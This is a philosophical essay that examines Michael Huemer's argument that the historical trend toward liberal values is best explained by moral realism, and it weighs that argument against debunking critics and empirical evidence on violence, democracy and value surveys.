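# Michael Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values to moral realism

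## The debunking challenge and Huemer's argument

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels, and that people can know some of these truths. A realist who condemns slavery believes it was also wrong in ancient Athens, whatever the Athenians thought of it. Antirealists, in the broad sense used here, hold either that there are no objective moral truths or that nobody knows any of them. Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, argues in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (2015) that societies have grown more liberal over the centuries because liberal values are objectively correct and people have slowly come to recognize this.

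Huemer wrote the article in reply to philosophers who doubt moral knowledge because of where moral beliefs come from. They argue that if evolution and upbringing explain these beliefs, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the beliefs matched an independent moral reality.

### Debunking arguments

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

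1. **Causal premise.** X explains a person's belief.
2. **Epistemic premise.** X does not track the truth.
3. **Conclusion.** The person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth if it tends to produce true beliefs. Flipping a coin does not, so someone who settles a question that way isn't justified in believing the answer once she remembers how she got it. A doting mother's affection doesn't track the truth about her son's conduct either, if she would admire it whatever he did.

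Kahane stresses that a debunker shows a belief to be unjustified, never false. A belief settled by a coin toss, for example, may still be true. A debunker of morality can therefore hope to establish that nobody knows any moral truths, but not that there are none. The causal premise also requires more than an irrelevant cause, since every belief has some in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, and this does nothing to discredit relativity. The debunker has to cite a cause that leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth. Ethics is still a tempting target, because people quickly run out of moral reasons and fall back on intuition. If the intuition is discredited, there may be nothing else to support the belief.

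Huemer finds that debunkers in practice cite three causes of moral beliefs: emotion, culture and natural selection. David Hume traced morality to sentiment. Others point to upbringing. People raised in strongly Christian or Islamic communities often judge homosexuality to be wrong, but they would probably have accepted it if they had grown up in ancient Greece. Evolutionary accounts explain, for example, the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, on the grounds that ancestors who felt this way left more surviving offspring.

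Tracing moral beliefs to emotions is not enough to debunk them, because emotions may be decent guides to moral facts even if they are poor guides to everything else. Feeling anger, for example, may partly be a way of perceiving an injustice. The debunker therefore has to explain what causes the emotions, and the answer is culture or genes. Moral beliefs vary so much between cultures that culture in general cannot be a reliable guide, and people have no independent reason to think that their own culture is an exception. Natural selection spreads whatever aids reproduction, and it is hard to see how grasping objective moral truth would have done so. Huemer thinks the most plausible debunking theory combines all three, with genes and culture shaping emotions, which in turn drive moral judgments. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's evidence that people mostly use moral reasoning to justify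 gut reactions they have already had, and an estimate that the heritability of political orientation is about 0.53.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street (2006) gave the evolutionary challenge a particularly sharp form in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of human values. Across times and cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, to favor their children and to repay those who treat them well. Creatures with the opposite values would have died out. Street thinks selection worked on cruder motivational tendencies, of a kind that chimpanzees seem to share, rather than directly on judgments such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies then influenced the judgments of creatures who could talk and reflect. If humans had evolved more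 like lions, whose males readily kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would presumably be very different.

Suppose this influence has no relation to the independent truths that realists believe in. Then people who rely on their values are like sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides steer, and who could arrive only by luck. A realist could reply that people have reflected on their values for millennia, and that reflection can correct the errors. Street grants that reflection has had a large influence. But she argues that people always assess a value in the light of other values, so if all the original values are contaminated, the values used to correct them are contaminated too.

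If evolutionary pressures on our moral judgments are related to moral truths, the realist has to say that ancestors who could grasp those truths did better than those who could not. Street calls this the tracking account, and she thinks it is bad science. A simpler hypothesis, the "adaptive link" account, is that people who judged that they should care for their offspring tended to do so, and so left more of them. This explanation does not require the judgment to be true. It also covers tendencies that an appeal to moral truth cannot explain, such as the readiness to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which many people now reject.

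Street thinks that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who do the valuing, so the evolutionary origin of those attitudes does not threaten these truths. She therefore does not conclude that nothing matters.

One realist reply that Street considers is especially close to Huemer's position. It holds that moral insight was perhaps a byproduct of other abilities, as the talent for astrophysics was, rather than something selection favored. She answers that an ability to detect independent moral truths would have to be highly specialized, and that specialized equipment, like the human eye, does not arise by accident. Huemer denies that the ability is specialized. As a rationalist intuitionist, he holds that people know basic moral truths through the same capacity of reason that gives them knowledge of mathematics. He takes Street's main target to be a dedicated moral sense, which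 he does not believe in either. His reply demands a lot of general reason, which has to reach moral facts that apparently cause nothing. Independent evidence that reason has influenced people's moral views would help, and Huemer looks for it in the historical record.

### The argument from the liberal trend

Huemer uses "liberalism" for a broad moral outlook, not for a party position or a precise ethical theory. A liberal in his sense

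- recognizes the moral equality of persons,
- promotes respect for the dignity of the individual, and
- opposes gratuitous coercion and violence.

Huemer admits that nearly every ethicist today is a liberal by this definition, but he thinks illiberal views have dominated most of human history. The three clauses fit together, since it makes sense not to coerce people if one regards them as equals with dignity. Huemer thinks this coherence makes liberalism a good candidate for the correct morality even before considering history. He uses "liberal realism" to mean the view that moral realism is true and the correct values are liberal.

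Huemer's realism is modest in three respects. He allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may amount to knowledge. He accepts that culture and genes explain much of what people believe about morality. And he thinks moral knowledge can be hard to get, so that a society may need centuries to accumulate it. This modesty makes his position easier to defend, because a realist needs only some moral beliefs to have a reliable source, while the debunker has to discredit all of them, including liberal ones. But if moral knowledge may be rare and slow to come, realism would have been compatible with many different histories, so the actual history is weaker evidence for it.

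The argument itself is short:

1. Over the centuries, many societies have moved toward liberal values on many different issues.
2. Evolution and culture, as debunkers appeal to them, cannot explain this without positing large coincidences.
3. Liberal realism can explain it.
4. So there is reason to accept liberal realism until a better account appears.

This is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. The evidence in premise 1 is the liberal trend: changes in practice and opinion on slavery, war, torture, execution, women's suffrage, racial segregation and colonial rule. For premise 2, Huemer argues that these changes came far too fast for genetic evolution, and that there is no reason to think liberals were having more children than their opponents. Cultural teaching explains why a given person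 today condemns slavery, but not why the culture itself changed, or why it changed in the same direction on so many issues. One could propose a separate cause for each change, such as an economic cause for abolition and a different one for women's suffrage, but then it would be a coincidence that all the changes fit a single moral outlook.

Huemer assumes that people have some substantive knowledge that does not come from experience, and he sets aside realists who think moral facts can be observed. So even if the rest of his argument succeeds, it shows that rationalist intuitionism is a better theory than antirealism but shows nothing about other kinds of realism.

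Premise 2 also does only limited damage to Street's position, since she never claimed that natural selection explains recent moral opinions in detail. She allows for social, cultural and historical influences and for rational reflection, and Hopster (2019) points out in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that other leading antirealists do too. Her main disagreement with Huemer is about whether reflection could have led people toward an independent truth, given the values they started with.

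Huemer argues that liberal beliefs mostly look like rejections of biases that genes or culture put there, rather than products of those biases. For example, evolutionary psychologists can explain why men came to hate a wife's infidelity, which threatened to leave them raising another man's child. Traditional religious law made adultery a capital crime. Today it is grounds for divorce, so opinion has moved away from what evolution would lead one to expect. Street herself remarks that more and more people reject the old favoritism toward the in-group. Both philosophers, then, accept that people can reason their way out of an evolved tendency, but they disagree about whether doing so leads toward moral truth. On Street's account, people who give up such a tendency have tested one inherited value against others, and nothing guarantees that the value that wins is any closer to a truth independent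 of them all.

### Does convergence support realism?

Antirealists have long argued that if there were moral facts people could know, cultures would not disagree about morality as deeply as they do. Huemer thinks this is partly right. Disagreement alone proves little, he argues, since the Iroquois believed the continents formed when a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back, and geology is still objective. But where people have some access to the facts, their views should eventually converge, as they have in mathematics and physics. Huemer argues that antirealists "can't have it both ways": if a complete failure to converge over millennia would be a reason to doubt realism, then convergence is a reason to believe it.

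Huemer is correct, as a point of logic, that if the absence of convergence would make realism less probable, its presence must make realism more probable. But the two effects need not be the same size. Suppose convergence had a 90 percent chance if realism is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false. A failure to converge would then be twice as likely on antirealism (20 percent against 10) and would cut the odds of realism in half, while convergence would raise those odds by only an eighth. If both views made convergence equally likely, observing it would not change the odds.

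The argument therefore depends on what antirealists should expect. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, reconstructs it with an explicit premise that antirealism predicts divergence, and then rejects that premise. Many antirealists have accepted the premise, which leaves them open to the charge of having it both ways, but an antirealist can avoid the charge by giving up the argument from disagreement. Cofnas does not need that argument, because he thinks self-interest and empathy would push societies toward liberalism whether or not there are moral truths. He concludes that convergence by itself favors neither side. Hopster similarly argues that realists and antirealists should both expect some convergence, because moral norms help societies solve problems of cooperation, and societies with similar problems will often arrive at similar norms.

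Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's explanation has a gap. "Some convergence" also need not be convergence on liberalism, since by Cofnas's own account early farming societies converged on steep and brutal hierarchies. An antirealist who wants to neutralize Huemer's evidence has to explain why the more recent movement has been toward liberalism. Neither side can use the symmetry claim in place of a detailed comparison of explanations.

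### How reformers move a society

Huemer needs an explanation of his own for premise 3, because "liberalism is correct" does not by itself tell anyone how a society came to adopt it. Huemer builds his account on five background assumptions:

- (a) Human beings have a general capacity, reason, that can give them substantive knowledge without observation.
- (b) They can apply this capacity to ethics.
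- (c) Non-rational influences, such as emotions and desires, also affect moral beliefs, though they do not strictly determine them.
- (d) Culture has such a grip that few people adopt a view radically at odds with their society's values. Small departures are easier and more common.
- (e) Individuals differ in moral sensitivity and in how far non-rational influences sway them.

He insists that he did not invent any of these claims to fit the history. Realists from Plato to W. D. Ross have found (a) and (b) plausible, (c) and (d) have empirical support, and we would expect (e) if moral judgment is a cognitive skill like any other.

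On Huemer's account, a society starts out with badly mistaken moral beliefs, just as early societies were mistaken about most subjects. Some members are a little less biased than the rest and notice some of the errors. Because of (d), they don't reach the whole truth, but they settle on a position somewhat closer to it than the prevailing one and press for reform. Once the society has shifted, the next generation of reformers starts from the new position and can get a little closer to the truth. These small steps add up over several centuries.

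Huemer's example is John Locke, whose *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) opposed religious persecution well before most of his contemporaries did, but refused to extend toleration to atheists on the ground that promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist". Almost nobody finds that argument plausible today. Huemer attributes it to the prejudices of Locke's time, and adds that once people had accepted toleration for all theists, it became possible to extend it to atheists. The case illustrates (d) very well, but it is less useful as evidence for (b), since an antirealist can also accept that opinion moves in short steps. Realists and antirealists disagree about whether Locke's step brought people nearer to a truth or only to what people think now.

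Huemer gives two reasons to expect the reformers to win. People who recognize their society's errors tend to be more rational and less biased than those who defend the status quo, so they come across better in debate. They also tend to be intelligent and reflective, and such people disproportionately end up in influential positions, as authors, professors and political leaders.

Neither reason is as strong as Huemer needs. Dissenters depart from the prevailing view in every direction, and the claim that the more rational ones become more liberal already assumes that liberal views are more rational. People with illiberal views can be influential too. To show how much attitudes have changed, Huemer himself quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola in praise of war, and all three were intelligent, reflective and widely read. Hopster adds a historical objection. If moral discovery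 resembled mathematical discovery, one would expect to find small groups of experts defending claims that were not obvious to others. Instead, he finds mostly interest groups demanding their due. Where a lone radical does appear, he suggests that the person may have been gifted at applying accepted norms consistently to new cases, which takes no special access to moral facts.

If the mechanism works as described, it gives Huemer an answer to debunkers who attribute moral beliefs to culture. Most people today condemn slavery because they grew up in a society that condemns it, and in another century they would have absorbed the opposite view. But most people also believe on trust that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and in another century they would have trusted someone who told them otherwise. Huemer argues that they still know the Earth's age because their society used a reliable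 method to work it out. Likewise, a moral belief absorbed from a culture can count as knowledge if the culture arrived at it reliably. He claims only that present-day societies know some of the things they must not do, such as keeping slaves, torturing suspects into confessing, or attacking people to take their land.

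## Whether societies have become more liberal

Huemer bases his first premise, that there has been a liberal trend, mainly on these changes:

| Area | Earlier | Later | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent death | 10 to 30 percent of all deaths in small-scale societies | A much smaller share in twentieth-century Europe and the United States | Millennia |
| Murder in Europe | About 35 per 100,000 people a year | About 3 per 100,000 | Since 1300 |
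| Torture and execution | Torture a normal way to investigate crimes; death penalty even for gossip or stealing cabbages | Torture illegal in Europe and most of the world | About 400 years |
| Slavery | Legal in many societies | Illegal in every country | About 200 years |
| Democracy | No country, by modern standards | About half of all countries | Since 1800 |
| Voting | Men only, even in democracies | Women vote in most of the world | Mostly since about 1920 |
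| Empire | Conquest a great achievement for a ruler | Independence for nearly all British and French colonies | Twentieth century |

Huemer took the figures for violent death from the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the economist Samuel Bowles, and the dates for abolition and women's suffrage from Wikipedia. For democracy he used Polity IV, a dataset that scores countries from −10 to 10, and counted every country with a score of 6 or more as a democracy.

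Huemer concludes that the trend toward liberal values has gone on for millennia, has sped up in the last two centuries and affects virtually every country. He also finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. He could make his argument with a much weaker claim, because a trend lasting a few centuries in many societies would still need an explanation.

### Practices and values

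Huemer wants to explain a change in what people believe to be right, but much of his evidence concerns what people do. He acknowledges that many factors may have reduced killing, and claims only that a change in values was one of them.

Cofnas argues that violence can fall sharply without a change in moral values. The murder rate in the United States fell by about half after the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly. He attributes most of the fall to better policing. In his older example, 2.7 percent of skeletons from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities show signs of violent trauma, compared with 13.4 percent of those from Native American hunter-gatherers. The cities' rulers were probably better at keeping the peace. It seems unlikely that people discovered the wrongness of murder when they moved there. These societies were also steeply hierarchical, so violence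 probably fell while people were becoming less equal.

High rates of violence are an equally poor guide to a society's values. War causes around 42 percent of male deaths among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, yet Cofnas quotes a Yanomamö warrior who told an anthropologist, "We are tired of fighting," and explained that his people could not trust their enemies.

Laws and public arguments are better evidence of values than death rates are. Aristotle described the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting. The Book of Exodus lets a master go unpunished if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed a former treasury secretary, Alexander Hamilton, in a duel over insulting remarks. Racial segregation was the law in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and Huemer thinks that anyone who proposed it now would seem to be making a tasteless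 joke. Better policing does not easily explain these changes. Cofnas accepts that attitudes to dueling and military glory have changed, and disputes only the reason.

Old books and laws mostly record the opinions of free and powerful men. Cofnas thinks that people at the bottom of a hierarchy have always wanted respect and freedom from coercion. If he is right, part of the liberal trend is a change in whose values became law, and most people's values may have changed less than the books suggest. Laws can also change faster than conduct. Hopster points out that slavery, racism and sexism are still widespread despite legal prohibitions.

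### How violent was prehistory?

The claim that the trend goes back millennia depends heavily on estimates of prehistoric violence, which researchers have revised downward. Keeley's book *War Before Civilization* (1996), one of Huemer's sources, also supplied much of the prehistoric data in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker's history of the decline of violence. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson criticized this evidence in *Pinker's List* (2013). According to the essay *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, Ferguson argued that several of Pinker's cases should be excluded because they are duplicates, are highly unusual, or consist of a single violent death, which is not enough evidence of war.

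Pinker put violent deaths at about 15 percent of all deaths in prehistoric societies. Gómez and colleagues later estimated about 2 percent, even though they counted every kind of killing from infanticide to war, according to Scientific American's *Was Civilization the Cure for Primordial Human Violence?* In *Violence Before Agriculture*, John Halstead and Phil Thomson note that Pinker's aim was to compare societies with and without states, which differs from estimating how violent people were before farming. In *2022 update on rates of violence in non state and state societies*, Pinker acknowledges that Halstead and Thomson's work lowers his early figures, but he thinks it confirms his main conclusions. He cites their estimate of 124 violent deaths a year per 100,000 hunter-gatherers.

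A rate of 124 killings per 100,000 people a year is still about forty times the present murder rate in Europe, although the European figure leaves out war. But that rate is hard to reconcile with Huemer's 10 to 30 percent. In a stable population with a life expectancy of 30 years, about 3,300 of every 100,000 people die each year, so 124 killings would be about 4 percent of deaths.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures of violence. An injured skeleton isn't always evidence of a killing. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* covers 2,363 individuals from the European Neolithic and reports regional averages of about 11 percent with head injuries of any kind and about 3 percent with lethal ones. Skeletons can also understate violence, because many wounds leave no mark on bone. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers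 of human violence* therefore warns against comparing absolute rates from skeletons with death rates recorded by anthropologists among living peoples.

The newer work also suggests that violence did not decline steadily. Even in Pinker's data, prehistoric hunter-gatherers seem to have been less violent than prehistoric farmers, according to Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath*. If so, the rate of violent death must have risen at least once before it fell, as the essay *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans* points out. A recent review of the skeletal evidence, which *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so* summarizes, suggests that centralized states do tend to reduce violence but that there was no single downward path from prehistory to the present. These findings weaken Huemer's claim about the trend over millennia, but not the evidence for the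 period since 1300.

### Equality among foragers

Cofnas has a second reason to doubt that the trend is so old. Huemer writes that highly illiberal views have dominated human history, but for most of that history people lived in small nomadic bands, which seem to have been strikingly egalitarian. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm documented that every nomadic foraging society on record prohibits political hierarchy, at least among men. Grown men in these societies do not tolerate direct orders from one another. Strict rules also require hunters to share the meat of large animals with the whole group. Women usually had less political influence than men, but men subjugated them far less than they later did in farming societies.

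The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably lived under a dominant male, as chimpanzees do today. On this account, hierarchy fell sharply when foragers ended such dominance, rose again after people took up farming about 10,000 years ago, and has been falling again in modern times. Equality has therefore followed a U shape since the first foragers, and the modern trend is partly a return to their way of life in this respect. The evidence is indirect, because it comes mainly from foragers whom anthropologists observed in the twentieth century, and bands that survived so long may not be typical of those that lived 50,000 years ago.

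Cofnas separates liberalism within a society from liberalism toward outsiders. Within a society, liberal principles may cover everyone or only a favored class, such as men or the dominant ethnic group. Foragers were strongly liberal among the men of the band, somewhat less so toward women, and hardly at all toward other groups, whom they sometimes exterminated. Cofnas cites Keeley's finding that war caused between 8 and 59 percent of male deaths in the societies surveyed. The highest figure is for the Jivaro of South America, who grow crops, so it may exaggerate how violent nomadic foragers were.

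Cofnas thinks modern societies have been converging on the principle that everyone within them counts equally, but have only partly extended it to outsiders. No mainstream politician proposes to share their country's resources with the world according to need. The United States spends less than 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 percent of likely voters thought this was too much, while 6 percent thought it was too little.

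Foreign aid is a demanding test of concern for outsiders, however, because a person can oppose gratuitous violence against foreigners without wanting to share her income with them. By Huemer's definition of liberalism, better evidence is that people admire conquest less than they once did, and that some colonial powers gave up territory after a vote, as France did with Guinea in 1958 and the United Kingdom did with Malta in 1964. Concern for outsiders is also the part of the modern trend that seems least like a return to earlier values.

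The forager evidence is a bigger problem for Huemer's explanation than for his premise. He supposes that societies start out with badly mistaken moral beliefs and gradually correct them. If bands of foragers already treated one another as equals, then by Huemer's standards people had part of the truth very early, and most of their descendants lost it for thousands of years. A realist can reply that kings and priests had an interest in teaching the opposite, but this would mean that moral knowledge is easier to lose than the comparison with mathematics suggests.

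### Regress and the decline of democracy

Hopster thinks the trend toward liberalism is less robust than Huemer suggests. The twentieth century brought two world wars and several genocides, and commitment to human equality has risen and fallen over the millennia. He suspects that the trend appears steady partly because of selection bias and a Western point of view. People can easily pick out issues on which their own society has moved toward their opinion. Huemer has a partial defense because he defines liberalism by its content, and whether a change makes people more equal before the law does not depend on whether the historian approves of it.

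Hopster also suggests how a realist could reply. Some cultures may at times have become more clouded by bias, and such local setbacks are compatible with long-run progress. He does not regard the overall trend as a fluke, and most of his case against Huemer concerns its explanation. The reply is reasonable, but a realist who uses it should say how long or widespread a reversal would have to be to count against the trend, since otherwise any reversal could be attributed to bias while advances were still counted as support for the theory.

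Huemer, using a source from 2011, wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe", a claim that can now be tested. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use a different measure, the Liberal Democracy Index of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which combines free elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. They count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Democracies therefore still make up about half of the world's countries, as they did in Huemer's account, but democracy has stopped spreading.

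The decline looks worse when countries are weighted by population. If every country counts equally, the index peaked in 2012 and has since fallen 10 percent, back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it peaked in 2003 and has fallen 30 percent, back to its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues estimate that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. A few large countries account for much of the difference between the two averages. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that fall.

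The retreat also affects other items on Huemer's list. Nord and colleagues report that torture grew substantially worse in 33 countries, as governments used it against political opponents.

Two decades of decline have not undone two centuries of growth from almost nothing, and by country averages nearly every region is still more democratic than it was 50 years ago. Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, the institute's founding director, considers today's turn to autocracy slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent. Moreover, the index measures institutions, and a leader can weaken the courts without persuading citizens that courts are bad. The figures therefore refute Huemer's forecast but do little to weaken his premise.

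### Are national values converging?

The best recent evidence about values themselves is the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since 1981. It doesn't fit Huemer's statement that societies worldwide are converging on a liberal value system. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm 2026) reviews an analysis of 40 questions about values. Between 1981 and 2022, variation between countries rose by 28 percent across all 40 questions, and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. More countries joined the survey over time, but the divergence remains when the comparison is limited to countries that took part in the same waves.

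The gap has widened most on questions about personal freedom, such as whether homosexuality, divorce, abortion and euthanasia are ever justifiable. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent when the survey first reached Australia to 18 percent in the latest results, while the share of Pakistanis who did so rose from 32 percent to 49 percent over Pakistan's surveys. On the seven questions with the most divergence, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa hardly changed. The gap widened mostly in the earlier waves of the survey and has grown more slowly since.

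Societies can diverge in their values even while all of them become more liberal. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Findings like these are compatible with Huemer's premise that many societies have moved in a liberal direction. They are harder to reconcile with his argument from convergence, which requires societies to be getting closer together.

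Other studies of the same survey give him some support. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compares 18 countries in the late 1990s and the early 2010s and reports a general shift toward the individualism of rich Western countries, with convergence on the qualities parents want in their children. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that formerly communist countries that joined the European Union had been moving toward Western views on personal freedom, while a new cultural divide was growing elsewhere in Europe. Convergence within a political bloc is weaker evidence for Huemer than convergence between societies with few ties to one another.

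All these surveys cover about four decades, so they cannot show whether countries are further apart now than in 1800, when slavery was still legal in much of the world. Their questions are mostly about family, sex, religion and authority. None are about whether people may own slaves or torture suspects, and agreement on those questions may already be so wide that there is little disagreement left to measure.

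## Explaining the trend without moral truth

Huemer's second premise is that evolution and culture cannot explain the liberal trend without large coincidences. He defends it by arguing that four rival explanations fail, and he leaves it to antirealists to find a better one. Cofnas and Hopster have made the most detailed attempts, and Huemer does not appear to have published a reply to either.

### Genes and threats

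The simplest evolutionary explanation is that some people carry genes for liberal values, and that these genes spread because cooperation is usually more beneficial than attempted conquest. Huemer replies that recorded history covers only a few thousand years, and it would be strange if such useful genes evolved in that time after failing to evolve in the previous 200,000 years. Supposing that the genes became useful only recently doesn't help either, because opinion has changed too fast for genetic evolution to explain. For example, nobody thinks American attitudes to race changed in the 1960s because racists suddenly began having fewer children.

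A more promising idea is that the same genes produce different values in different conditions. Perhaps people tend toward illiberal views when resources are scarce and liberal ones when they feel secure. Huemer objects that aristocrats were rich and secure, yet they oppressed others. The genes might instead respond to the wealth of the whole society, but he thinks such genes would have had no time to evolve, because almost everyone who ever lived was born into a poor society.

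Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), offer a theory that avoids the problem of time. They compare human morality to the water flea, some species of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect predators. Armor takes resources to grow, so a flea does better if it grows it only when needed. Hostility to outsiders also has drawbacks, because it rules out trade, marriage and alliances. Early humans did all three with other groups, but they also caught diseases from strangers and fought them for resources. Selection could therefore have favored people who became more hostile when they saw signs of threat and less so when they did not. The theory requires only that our ancestors faced varying levels of danger, not that they lived in rich societies. It may also explain the aristocrats, who could still fear their rivals despite being wealthy.

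Buchanan and Powell cite a strong correlation across cultures between infectious disease and hostility to outsiders. They also cite experiments using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. The experiments are good evidence that moral norms vary with economic conditions, but weaker evidence for an evolved response to threat, because markets could change norms through culture alone.

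On this theory, inclusive morality is a luxury good that people can lose if harsh conditions return or if leaders persuade them that such conditions have returned. The theory therefore accounts for reversals easily, but it explains only part of the trend. Cofnas points out that men oppressed women because they had more power and could ignore what women wanted, not because they saw women as a dangerous foreign group.

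### From the tribe to everyone

The philosopher Peter Singer proposed that evolution gave people a concern for members of their own group, which they then extended to outsiders through reasoning. Huemer answers that this extension requires the moral premise that insiders and outsiders do not differ in any morally significant way. Logic alone does not establish this premise, because people can coherently believe they owe more to their tribe than to outsiders, just as many believe they owe more to their families than to strangers. Natural selection would, if anything, work against belief in the premise. If Singer says that reason shows the premise is true, he has accepted Huemer's view of moral knowledge.

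Huemer adds that many liberal changes did not widen the circle of concern. People gave up dueling, for example, even though the men who fought duels were already inside the circle. Caring about a larger group was also not why people stopped executing thieves or condemning premarital sex.

Hopster thinks antirealists can explain why moral concern spread beyond the tribe by appealing to consistency reasoning, the practice of treating like cases alike. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Victor Kumar, a vegetarian asks a friend who owns a dog and eats meat how factory farming differs from dog fighting, which the friend abhors. The friend can give up factory-farmed meat, stop condemning dog fights, or look for a relevant difference. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality put similar questions to people who already claimed rights for themselves.

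Hopster concedes that becoming more consistent does not necessarily make a society more liberal. Some societies have become more consistent by excluding more people. Which cases count as alike is itself a moral question, so consistency alone does not supply Huemer's missing premise. Hopster answers that other forces pushed societies in a liberal direction, such as Europe's experience of Nazi rule and the entry of formerly excluded groups into moral debate. This explains why people came to accept the premise, which is all an antirealist needs, though it does not show that the premise is true.

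The changes that did not widen the moral circle need other explanations. Cofnas suggests that men gave up dueling because the law had become effective enough to settle their grievances. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander has a character argue that strict sexual morality made sense when promiscuity spread incurable disease, and that it weakened after penicillin. Each suggestion is plausible, but Huemer considers it too great a coincidence for every change to have a separate cause.

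### How large is the coincidence?

Huemer uses American slavery to illustrate the problem. Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to win the Civil War, since it raised Union morale and encouraged slaves in the South to escape. That explains abolition in one country, but every other country abolished slavery too. A shift from farming to industry might explain abolition everywhere, but not the other liberal changes.

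The strength of this argument depends on whether the changes were independent. Huemer lists nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonization. Suppose, for illustration, that opinion on each issue was equally likely to move in a liberal or an illiberal direction, and that under liberal realism there was a 90 percent chance that all nine would turn liberal.

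| Rival explanation | Chance that all nine turn liberal | How strongly the evidence favors realism |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent causes | 1/512 | About 460 to 1 |
| Three independent causes, each moving three issues | 1/8 | About 7 to 1 |
| One common cause | 1/2 | 1.8 to 1 |

If the common cause were itself likely to push in a liberal direction, even the small advantage in the last row could disappear.

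Hopster argues that the changes were far from independent. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to either slavery or racism encouraged opposition to the other. Decolonization and democracy both drew on the ideal of popular sovereignty, and the movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations after the same world war. Alexander's character compares the spread of liberalism to that of the necktie, which important people wear in France, Russia, China and Nigeria without anyone concluding that ties are objectively correct.

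Mutual influence explains why the changes happened together, but as Hopster admits, it doesn't explain why they went in a liberal direction. He explains the direction by the function of moral norms. Industry and global trade brought people of different ethnicities into regular contact, and liberal norms helped them cooperate. This explanation is rather loose, because Nazi Germany was an industrial society too. Hopster counts it as a virtue that antirealists can explain both progress and regress, but a theory that could have accommodated any history gets little support from what actually happened.

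Huemer's argument has a similar problem with hindsight, because he chose his nine issues after seeing how they turned out. Alexander's character remarks that in 1750 Europeans had been colonizing other peoples for about three centuries. An observer then could have used the same kind of argument to conclude that colonialism was objectively right.

### Self-interest, empathy and peace

Cofnas holds that people at the bottom of a hierarchy have always wanted respect and freedom from coercion. This gives a more specific reason why the trend is liberal. These people are usually the majority, and when they gain power, they push for norms that serve their interests, which are liberal norms by Huemer's definition. A single cause could therefore move opinion on many issues in a liberal direction.

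One group's success also encourages others. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared that "All men are born free and equal." She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the revolutionaries' Declaration of the Rights of Man with a declaration of the rights of woman. The revolutionaries later executed her and banned women's clubs.

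A realist might say that each victory helped the next group to recognize a truth about its own rights. Cofnas asks why, in that case, the American colonists failed to apply the truth to their slaves. Huemer could reply that reformers rarely see far beyond the prejudices of their time. But the colonists overlooked the rights of people whose enslavement benefited them, which is what we would expect if self-interest shaped their views.

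The self-interest of a majority cannot explain why weak minorities also won rights. Cofnas therefore adds empathy as an explanation, which most people feel for those who suffer unless fear or hatred suppresses it. Abolitionists appealed to it effectively by circulating drawings of conditions on slave ships. Cofnas also cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who found that medieval rules of etiquette were more likely to survive if they prohibited something disgusting. Rules against acts that upset people, such as harming others, seem to last.

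Peace then reinforces these feelings. As governments suppressed violence, people saw less of it and became more sensitive to it. Crowds once watched executioners torture criminals to death. Later, governments hanged them in public, then behind closed doors, and many eventually abolished execution. Trade and nuclear weapons made war between major powers less attractive, so martial values lost their purpose.

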